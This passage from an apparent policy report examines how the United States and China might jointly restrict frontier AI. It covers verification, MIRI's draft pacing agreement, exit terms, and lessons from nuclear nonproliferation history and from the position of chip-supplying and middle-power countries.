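The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With d = 0.9, p = 0.2, S = 20, G = 50 and c = 1, the right side is 8, so q must be at least 0.31. If the deal is worth only 10 to the two states together, q must be at least 0.86.

Spies might discover 31 percent of attempts but probably not 86 percent, so the less valuable deal would need inspections. These would raise q, but they would also raise what the inspecting state could gain from a conflict. If it gets 60 from keeping the deal and 55 from breaking it, and inspections add 10 to the value of breaking it, the state will break it. (All these numbers are invented.)

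Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic politics, which earlier scholars blamed for the scarcity of agreements, are difficult mainly because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

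*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use them. States reached almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. The paper calls this combination the "dead zone". General-purpose AI seems to belong there, since the same data center can serve a bank and an army.

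### Access restrictions and training limits compared

A limit on training would be hard to verify because inspectors would need to know what a rival's chips were computing, and some of those chips would be doing military or intelligence work.

A ban on publishing weights largely avoids the problem that inspections can expose secrets. Published weights are visible to everyone, so a breach would almost certainly be detected without inspectors. Openly sold hosted access is similar, because each side can check the other's restrictions by submitting test applications for access, which reveal little sensitive information.

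Checks for secret customers and on the security of model weights could also expose sensitive information. Customer records could show a rival government what banks, ministries and intelligence agencies ask a model to do. Inspecting a developer's security would show the rival where it is weak, as inspecting a military base would. That could make such an inspection more dangerous than one that only counted chips.

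A government gains less from secretly serving a customer than from secretly training a model, so the two governments could accept a lower chance of catching a secret sale. They could reasonably choose to let some sales go undetected rather than open their customer records to each other.

The two governments would have to be strict about the security of model weights, since one theft could undo the whole restriction. Each would probably have to use its own auditors, working to a published standard, and accept the findings of the other's auditors.

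### MIRI's draft agreement

In the pacing agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025, the United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body below it would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
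| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is low. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used almost six times as much compute as the limit allows, and the largest Chinese training runs used about 20 times as much. Developers could not legally train another model on that scale.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which it would update at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would monitor the declared chips continuously, with tools such as cameras and power measurements. If the inspectors could not be confident about what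 the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while specialized work in fields such as medicine could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

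Research is harder to observe than training. According to Scher, about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. But proving that an idea works at full scale takes much more compute, and most people obey the law. He guesses that a ban would still cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative.

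A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours, and no country would receive more than 20 inspections of this kind a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, gives the inspected country no right to refuse, though no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The draft partly compensates for the veto by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and by forbidding them to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence tools.

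Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government would accept such risks only if it valued the deal enormously. MIRI values it that highly because it expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, but neither government has taken that position.

A joint restriction would not need most of these measures. It would need rules on which customers developers may serve and how developers must protect model weights, and the draft has no article on either. Under the draft, though, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and could also bar them from renting chips or using hosted models. A country could end its exclusion by joining and accepting inspections, an option that a broad joint restriction would not offer.

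Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing among the steps governments could take immediately, along with common standards for open-weight models that might help someone build biological or other weapons. The September 2026 incident channel resembles such a hotline. Common standards would be a direct start on a narrow joint restriction, but the two governments have not announced any.

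### Responding to a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then require more monitoring, order the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block action against itself.

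The draft would let a country act alone, as a last resort, to stop superintelligence by sabotaging a project, seizing chips or bombing a data center. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. Even so, an American strike on a Chinese data center could start a war between two nuclear powers. It would also be far out of proportion to a broken promise about which customers get access.

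If one side breaches a joint restriction, the other's obvious response is to reopen its own sales, but it might hesitate. NIPP (2026), the American defense think tank that expects China to cheat on AI arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations. It says the United States keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. If so, the delay in the repeated game should run until Washington responds, not just until it discovers the breach. A government may also stay silent to protect its sources, since, as Coe and Vaynman note, revealing evidence of cheating may make the next case harder to detect.

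Washington would probably hesitate less to act on suspected violations of an access restriction than of a missile treaty, because American companies losing customers to Chinese ones would complain to Congress. Those companies would also have a reason to exaggerate weak evidence of cheating, so the greater danger may be that a government reopens sales too soon.

### Leaving the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier treaties or pairs of treaties deal with termination. None specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a member may leave, often after giving notice that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

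Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute. During that time, a new organization would propose the safety conditions for loosening the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A member could leave earlier with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data center build so far took about four months, so a member could resume development before an outsider finished building one. MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. A departing country would also have to surrender or disable its covered chips before it left, which seems very unlikely for either the United States or China.

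Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, so a member that cheated would mainly lose its reputation. That may do little to deter the United States or China, which already accuse each other of bad faith over chips and distillation. Threats over trade would probably matter more.

A fixed end date also has drawbacks. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. In the repeated game, governments also have less future cooperation to lose as the end approaches. The possible extension helps, because nobody can be sure when the agreement will end.

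Changes of government create similar uncertainty, and the United States will elect a new president in 2028. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

An access restriction would need different exit terms from a limit on training. A country that leaves a training limit needs months to build anything new, but one that leaves an access restriction can publish a model's weights the same day, and nobody can recall them. The agreement should therefore require notice mainly before open-weight releases. Four months' notice would give defenders some time to fix flaws that attackers could find with the released model. Developers could resume selling hosted access with less notice, since they can cut customers off again.

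The two governments would also need a rule for when individual models could be released while the agreement was in force. Once someone outside the agreement publishes an equally capable model, keeping an older American or Chinese one closed no longer protects anyone. Without a shared test for when that has happened, one government could release an old model in good faith and the other could reasonably take it for cheating.

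## How great powers have restricted dangerous technology together

From the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, while each kept adding to its own arsenal. This is the closest precedent for a joint restriction on AI, because the two governments denied a technology to others without giving it up themselves and without trusting each other much. The cooperation took more than twenty years to develop. In 1963, Washington sought Soviet help against China, which was about to build its first bomb, but Moscow declined.

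### The approach to Moscow in 1963

The Soviet Union helped start China's nuclear program. In 1957 it promised Beijing a sample bomb, but the two governments fell out, and Moscow broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts a year later. President John F. Kennedy's administration watched the program with U-2 spy planes and satellites, and raised the possibility of joint action with the Soviets, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). As early as January 1963, the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested that Washington and Moscow together could force China to stop, according to declassified documents in Burr and Richelson's collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

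American planners also considered acting alone. Their options included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, and air attacks with conventional or nuclear weapons (The Diplomat, *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017). At a White House meeting in June, someone mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, according to the diary of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (Unredacted, *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*, 2014). But the Pentagon warned that force would not keep China from the bomb in the long run without Soviet cooperation, presumably because China could rebuild and Moscow could help it.

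In July Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. He seems to have been ready to make concessions for Soviet help. Burr and Richelson report that William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, later said Kennedy would have given up the multilateral force. This was a planned fleet of NATO ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several member countries. Moscow objected to it because it would have given West Germans a part in handling nuclear weapons.

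The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep China from getting a nuclear bomb, but they did not act together to stop it. According to Unredacted, Khrushchev would not admit to any worry about China. He was probably more worried than he let on. In September 1963, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb (Hughes 1963, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). But Moscow and Beijing were competing to lead the world's communist parties, and the Soviet government would have lost much of those parties' support if it had helped Americans attack a communist country.

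China tested its first nuclear bomb on October 16, 1964. Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, the roles reversed, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration gave him no encouragement.

### How the collusion worked

Scholars have usually explained the later cooperation either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to go without nuclear weapons, or as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave them up in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) argues that the coercion and the bargain depend on each other. Countries that want the bomb whatever they are offered will spoil a bargain unless somebody coerces them, and coercion is practical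 for the superpowers only if most countries comply without it.

Suppose, for example, that 30 countries could build a bomb. Five want one whatever happens, and the other 25 want one only if a neighbor gets one. If the superpowers stop the five, the other 25 have no reason to start, so the superpowers need to police only five countries. If they let the five go ahead, they may soon have to stop all 30, which they could not do.

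Both superpowers have to take part because the countries that need coercing are often allied with one of them. Suppose Washington threatens to withdraw its troops from an ally unless the ally ends its nuclear program. If Moscow then offers the ally protection or a reactor, the ally can refuse, and Washington has damaged its alliance without stopping the program. Each superpower will therefore press its allies hard only if it expects the other not to exploit the quarrel. Coe and Vaynman describe an arrangement in which each superpower restrained its own allies, accepted the other doing the same, and offered no help to countries that wanted the bomb. They call this collusion because the superpowers reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and placed the burden on other countries.

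The temptation to sell to outsiders creates the same problem for a joint restriction on AI.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have worked together to restrict nuclear weapons in the 1950s but saw more to gain from arming selected allies. The Soviet Union helped China, while the United States helped Britain and placed nuclear weapons with other NATO members. But France, which tested a bomb in 1960, left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with the Soviet Union. After that, both superpowers preferred allies that depended on them to allies with their own nuclear weapons.

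The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about the cause. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of scholars' reviews, he argues that the change came mainly from Soviet missiles. While the United States was nearly invulnerable, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself, even though congressional inspectors found in 1960 that American control over weapons in Europe had become dangerously weak. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, a war started by an ally could destroy the United States, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger feel more immediate. Nuti adds that Moscow cared far more about West Germany than about China.

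The two explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If Nuti is right, the United States will agree to a joint restriction when it feels as vulnerable to Chinese AI as China does to American AI, so a large American lead makes a deal less likely. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the two governments first have to learn from experience that sharing the technology with allies backfires. Neither has yet had that experience with a foreign ally. The nearest equivalents are domestic, since a developer can publish a model that its own government would rather have kept closed.

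Cameron's account in *What History Can Teach* falls between these two. He argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance because they feared that a less bipolar world would make war between them more likely.

### The treaty of 1968

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognized only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, because they had tested a weapon before January 1, 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear sites.

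In exchange, the treaty recognized every country's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to work toward eliminating their arsenals (*The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty). These two promises are the model for proposals to give countries civilian AI if they accept limits on dangerous AI.

Historians doubt that the exchange meant much to the superpowers. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, review research by Dane Swango, who found that the promise of civilian technology was only a small American concession. Washington had exported reactors before the treaty, and afterwards it still chose whom to help according to its wider interests. At the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, the countries without nuclear weapons harshly criticized the lack of progress on disarmament. That year China's vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian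 official that treaties were pieces of paper which governments could tear up at any time, a remark he attributed to Henry Kissinger.

The superpowers put more effort into getting signatures. Moscow's main target was West Germany. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a third world war. West Germany signed in 1969.

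Each superpower had its own ways of keeping countries on its side from developing nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programs. In 1976, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium extraction plant after American officials threatened to review the whole security relationship. The Soviet Union took back the used fuel from reactors it supplied to Eastern Europe so that its allies could not extract plutonium from it. In 1985 it got North Korea to join the NPT by promising to build power reactors there, but North Korea violated the treaty and left in 2003.

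### The suppliers' group and South Africa

On May 18, 1974, India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never signed the NPT and broke no treaty, so the test showed that treaty commitments alone could not keep civilian nuclear exports from being used to make explosives. Countries that exported nuclear equipment competed for customers, and they could win orders by asking fewer questions about how the equipment would be used.

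The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The first seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They agreed on common conditions of sale, including IAEA inspection and a promise by the buyer not to make nuclear explosives. They also agreed to show restraint in selling uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction technology, the two kinds that produce bomb material. The group has no treaty or penalties, and its members apply the rules through their own export laws.

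France was the difficult member, because it had refused to join the NPT and earned money from nuclear exports. William Burr's research, which Gheorghe reviews in Gavin and colleagues, follows Kissinger's efforts between 1974 and 1976 to bring France in. Securing its participation meant settling for only the restrictions that every exporter would accept. West Germany was also a member, but it kept a large 1975 deal with Brazil that included the sensitive technologies, and resisted President Jimmy Carter's pressure to cancel it.

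An agreement on access to AI models would resemble this group more than the treaty, because it would mainly have to settle which customers to serve and on what terms. The two governments could likewise write common conditions and apply them through national law. Starting would be easier in one respect, because they would need to bring in only two sets of exporters instead of seven. They would also face the old and reasonable suspicion that a seller who refuses a customer on safety grounds may be protecting its lead. John Krige, another historian whom Gheorghe reviews, describes how Washington used its nuclear ties with Britain to protect American technological superiority in gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

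The clearest case of the superpowers acting together came in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert and Moscow told Washington. American intelligence confirmed the site. South Africa was aligned with the West, so the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had far more influence there than the Soviet Union did. They demanded an explanation, and South Africa assured Carter that it would not conduct a test.

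The pressure prevented the test, but South Africa secretly built six weapons over the next twelve years, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

### How many countries got the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four then, and there are nine now. More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. The table lists the countries that built them after Kennedy spoke.

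| Country | First test or weapon | What the superpowers did |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1964 | Discussed joint action but took none |
| Israel | Late 1960s | Washington accepted an undeclared arsenal |
| India | 1974 | Moscow did not criticize the test, both joined the suppliers' group |
| South Africa | Around 1980, dismantled by 1991 | Stopped a test together in 1977, Washington later accepted secrecy |
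| Pakistan | 1980s | Washington set its objections aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| North Korea | Test in 2006 | Moscow had brought it into the NPT in 1985 |

Kennedy's number is a poor baseline for judging the regime (the treaty and the export rules and pressure that back it). He was describing a possibility, partly to win support for a test ban, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, while earlier studies had found little effect. The question is hard to settle with statistics because countries without nuclear ambitions join the treaty readily, which makes it look more effective than it is. Pressure, in turn, looks less effective than it is because the superpowers apply it most to the countries that most want a bomb.

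In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin credits American policy more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that stopping their spread to both friends and enemies has been as central to American strategy since 1945 as containing the Soviet Union or opening markets. The United States used legal agreements, threats and reassurance, and when a country got the bomb anyway, it tried to limit the consequences. Reassurance mostly meant promising to defend allies with American nuclear weapons so that they would not need their own.

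Nuti thinks this makes American policy look too consistent. In his account, both superpowers dropped non-proliferation whenever something more urgent came up. When the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said of non-proliferation in Pakistan: "we will now set that aside for the time being." Moscow had ignored India's 1974 test partly because a nuclear India could help balance China and because West Germany had by then signed the NPT. Scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller reply that Washington never gave up completely, since it still got Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their programs hidden and untested for years.

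American pressure and protection probably did more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alone to stop several US allies from building nuclear weapons. That would make the regime hard to copy for AI, even though two governments can write a treaty fairly easily. The United States could offer South Korea protection against a nuclear attack in place of a bomb. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious equivalent to offer a country that wants frontier AI to run its hospitals and factories.

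The table lists six countries as exceptions over about forty years, and the superpowers tolerated at least three of them for strategic reasons. With AI, if one tolerated country published a model's weights, it would undo the restriction for everyone.

### Agreements that failed

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once international controls were working. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work worldwide, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards.

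Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 because the Soviet Union would have had to stop first. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had atomic weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. The Soviets tested a bomb three years later. Beijing could refuse limits on AI for the same reason if the United States builds a lead before negotiating them, as Amodei prefers.

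The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a weaker power will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rivals. The treaty capped total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan, with less for France and Italy. Japan had wanted a better ratio, but it also got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet enough to defend its own waters. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet designed.

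The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. Japan accepted this ratio in return for security, and it held for over a decade. By the 1930s, Japanese naval officers saw it as a humiliation, and a government with ambitions in China wanted a fleet that could do more than defend Japan. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and in December 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended two years later. An agreement that fixed China's share of frontier compute well below the American share would likewise depend on Chinese leaders remaining satisfied with what that share let them do.

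The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. At about the time it signed, the Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it, and the West learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

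In the repeated game, that is a detection delay of about 17 years, or 68 three-month periods. A government with a d of 0.9 would count a loss that far away at less than 0.1 percent of its value, so the threat of losing the agreement would hardly deter it. A joint restriction would face the same problem with promises whose violations are hardest to detect, such as the promise not to serve customers in secret.

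### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The United States and the Soviet Union had been through about two decades of rivalry, several crises and a near war when they signed the NPT. In his debate with McGuire for CFR, Mallaby points out that China had no part in the experiences that frightened Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban crisis, Chinese leaders were dealing with the aftermath of a famine, and the country has since learned that technology made it richer. Neither the United States nor China has yet had an AI accident on the scale of the Cuban crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists but did not bring the two governments close to war.

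The second difference is that plutonium is easier to control than an AI model. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and a country needs large plants and years of work to produce that much. Inspectors can weigh it to check whether any is missing. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and can then make a thousand more copies. Unlike a bomb, a model can also be used repeatedly.

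Hosted access is closer to the nuclear pattern. Like the Soviet practice of taking back used fuel, it gives the customer the benefit while the supplier keeps the dangerous part. In an example from Mallaby, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off an attacker who was using their models to hack a Mexican target, which would have been impossible if the attacker had been running a downloaded model.

Governments also owned the early nuclear programs. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on bomb material and made information about weapons design secret from the moment of its creation. By contrast, private companies build frontier AI, and many of them in both countries have published their work. McGuire agrees with Mallaby that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, but he notes that an American ban on publishing them would raise free speech questions. Chinese developers would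 have little hope of challenging a similar ban in court, so a promise to impose one would be legally safer for China.

The commercial difference may be the most damaging one. The NPT could offer countries nuclear power and withhold the bomb because the two are partly separate. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. India's 1974 test showed that a civilian program can still help produce a bomb. Frontier models may not allow even this partial separation, since repairing software and attacking it draw on the same ability. The two governments would have to restrict particular users or uses instead of particular products. A country that accepted an older or more limited model would also give up far more than one that did without a bomb, since few countries expected nuclear weapons to make them richer.

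An AI agreement would also have to keep up with faster technical change than the nuclear agreements did. The United Nations first called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the NPT took effect nine years later. The suppliers' group took two years to agree on its first guidelines. A bomb designed in 1945 would still destroy a city, so the rules did not need constant updating, and the list of nuclear powers could close on a fixed date. An AI agreement that took even two years to negotiate would take effect several generations of models late unless its threshold adjusted automatically. The naval powers also had to extend their limits. After they capped battleships in 1922, they began to compete in cruisers, which they had to limit in a second treaty in 1930.

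Perry World House raises another objection, from the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The Cold War superpowers could cooperate against accidental launches because neither wanted one, but many dangerous uses of AI are useful to armies and spies. Neither the United States nor China will give up its ability to break into the other's computers. This is a good argument against mutual disarmament but a weaker one against keeping the technology from others. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own bombs while trying to keep other countries from getting them, and the NPT required little more of them than a promise to negotiate disarmament.

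### What its defenders still take from it

Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, bases the comparison on hardware. Frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible data centers, and he argues that its supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. In 2024 he expected that governments would have to watch only the 5 to 10 largest companies. He said that some developments would weaken his case, including large improvements in algorithms and ways to train one model across scattered sites. Algorithms have since improved enough to weaken it somewhat, judging by the small amount of compute behind Kimi K2.5. The comparison therefore now fits the development of the most advanced models better than the spread of last year's best models.

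McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control before he turned to AI, draws a narrower lesson from permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from going off without a code. He says the United States, which developed the locks, quietly cooperated with Moscow on them because neither side wanted a thief or a rogue officer to be able to start a war. He thinks the United States and China might reach similar understandings on AI. He argues against Mallaby that the superpowers cooperated while competing fiercely, and that neither had to give the other its most advanced technology. An AI equivalent might be a shared method for protecting model weights against theft, which would help both countries without requiring either to give up its lead.

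On whether China would take part at all, Mallaby reports hearing a lively debate about keeping AI models in line with human intentions when he visited Chinese companies and universities. He had not expected this from what people say in Washington. He also argues that if the US and China both opposed powerful open-weight models, they could impose the limit on almost everyone else, because the rest of the world depends on American chips and only China has a hope of building a full alternative. This is the logic of the suppliers' group with fewer members. The argument depends on both countries being equally strict with their own friends and each other's, which the superpowers often were not.

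The nuclear nonproliferation regime can also be defended by a more modest standard of success. In 1956 Harold Stassen, President Dwight Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, said the American aim was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' nuclear weapons programs, according to the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. By that standard the regime did well even in countries it failed to stop, since South Africa never tested a weapon and Pakistan didn't test one until 1998. A joint restriction on AI could also do no more than delay outsiders. But the nuclear delays lasted ten or twenty years, long enough for diplomats to change a government's mind, while a delay of a year or two in AI would mainly give programmers time to fix software.

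Julia Macdonald, another of the forum's reviewers, asked in 2017 whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. China's nuclear record is mixed. Beijing called the 1963 test ban a fraud and stayed out of the NPT until 1992, as McGuire reminded Mallaby. By most accounts, it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. But it later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and took part in the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's program.

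China came to support restrictions on nuclear weapons after it had secured its own arsenal and recognition as one of the five nuclear powers. If it followed the same pattern with frontier AI, Beijing would help keep the technology from others once it was confident of having it. The lead-first plan proposes the opposite order. Such cooperation may not last even for nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the nuclear regime depends on.

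## The position of other countries

The United States and China could decide between themselves which foreigners to serve, but they depend on other countries to build frontier AI. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply machines, memory and manufacturing for the leading chips. Under a broad joint restriction, the two governments would be asking these countries to keep supplying chips for models they could not use. Wealthy countries such as Canada and France would face two sellers that had agreed not to compete for their business. Poorer countries would stop getting new versions of the free models that many of them rely on.

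### Countries that supply the chips

The suppliers' strongest threat is to stop deliveries. If the United States planned to double its AI compute every year and new chips stopped arriving, it would have half the planned compute after one year and a quarter after two. It could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train their successors.

Carrying out this threat would hurt the United States far more than China, which already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and makes some of its own chips. It might even help China catch up. All four suppliers also rely on the United States for defense. The US government can put pressure on their companies too, because ASML's best machines use light sources from a factory in San Diego, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that depend on American technology.

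When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it needed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same, because Chinese companies could otherwise have bought similar machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. Both allies found it hard to refuse, and they had new controls in force by September 2023 even though their companies stood to lose sales.

European governments could bargain better if they acted together. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its position despite ASML's dominance in lithography. It adds that the US National Security Strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage.

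Other countries could more realistically demand guaranteed access to models than an end to the restriction. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could offer to keep supplying chips and to enforce the agreed customer checks, in return for the same access as American companies. Taiwan has at least as much to offer but would have the most trouble getting a written promise, because Beijing claims the island and would probably refuse to sign a text that treated Taiwan as a separate party.

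### Wealthy countries without a frontier developer

After Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, Canada, the European Union, Japan and other governments asked for access so that they could prevent attacks, as Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported for Bloomberg. Only an American company could provide it. In January, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned that middle powers should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the largest cloud companies).

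*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) considers what other countries could do if the United States and China shared their best models only with trusted partners. Leicht thinks each country would have to choose one of the two as its patron and make itself too useful to abandon. It would also have to show that it could protect model weights, secure its data centers and enforce export controls.

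This advice assumes that the patrons compete. Under a broad joint restriction, Washington would have promised Beijing not to share frontier models with most US allies, so an ally could do everything Leicht recommends and still be refused. It could not turn to China either. Its best chance would be to win an exemption before the two governments signed, while Washington still needed its help.

Many of these governments also want controls on frontier AI. In the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The United Kingdom did not join them. In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed a "Paris call" together with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some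 independent testing and give early warnings of danger. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

These countries might well support the narrow version of the agreement, aimed at criminals and terrorists, if they helped run it. They could also help with verification. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that they could evaluate models independently and act as neutral parties when the great powers check each other's compliance.

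Other countries could also worry less about the frontier. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries like Canada and the UK will not win a race for ever larger models, but that using AI widely in factories, hospitals and shipping often matters as much as having a slightly better model. This is a good reason not to panic over a gap of a few months. The argument is weaker if the gap keeps growing, and it hardly applies if an attacker has a model that finds flaws the defender's model misses.

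### Pax Silica

Most of the supplier states and many other wealthy countries have already joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 participants had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan's position is less clear. The Elcano Royal Institute lists it as a guest, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts it as part of the group.

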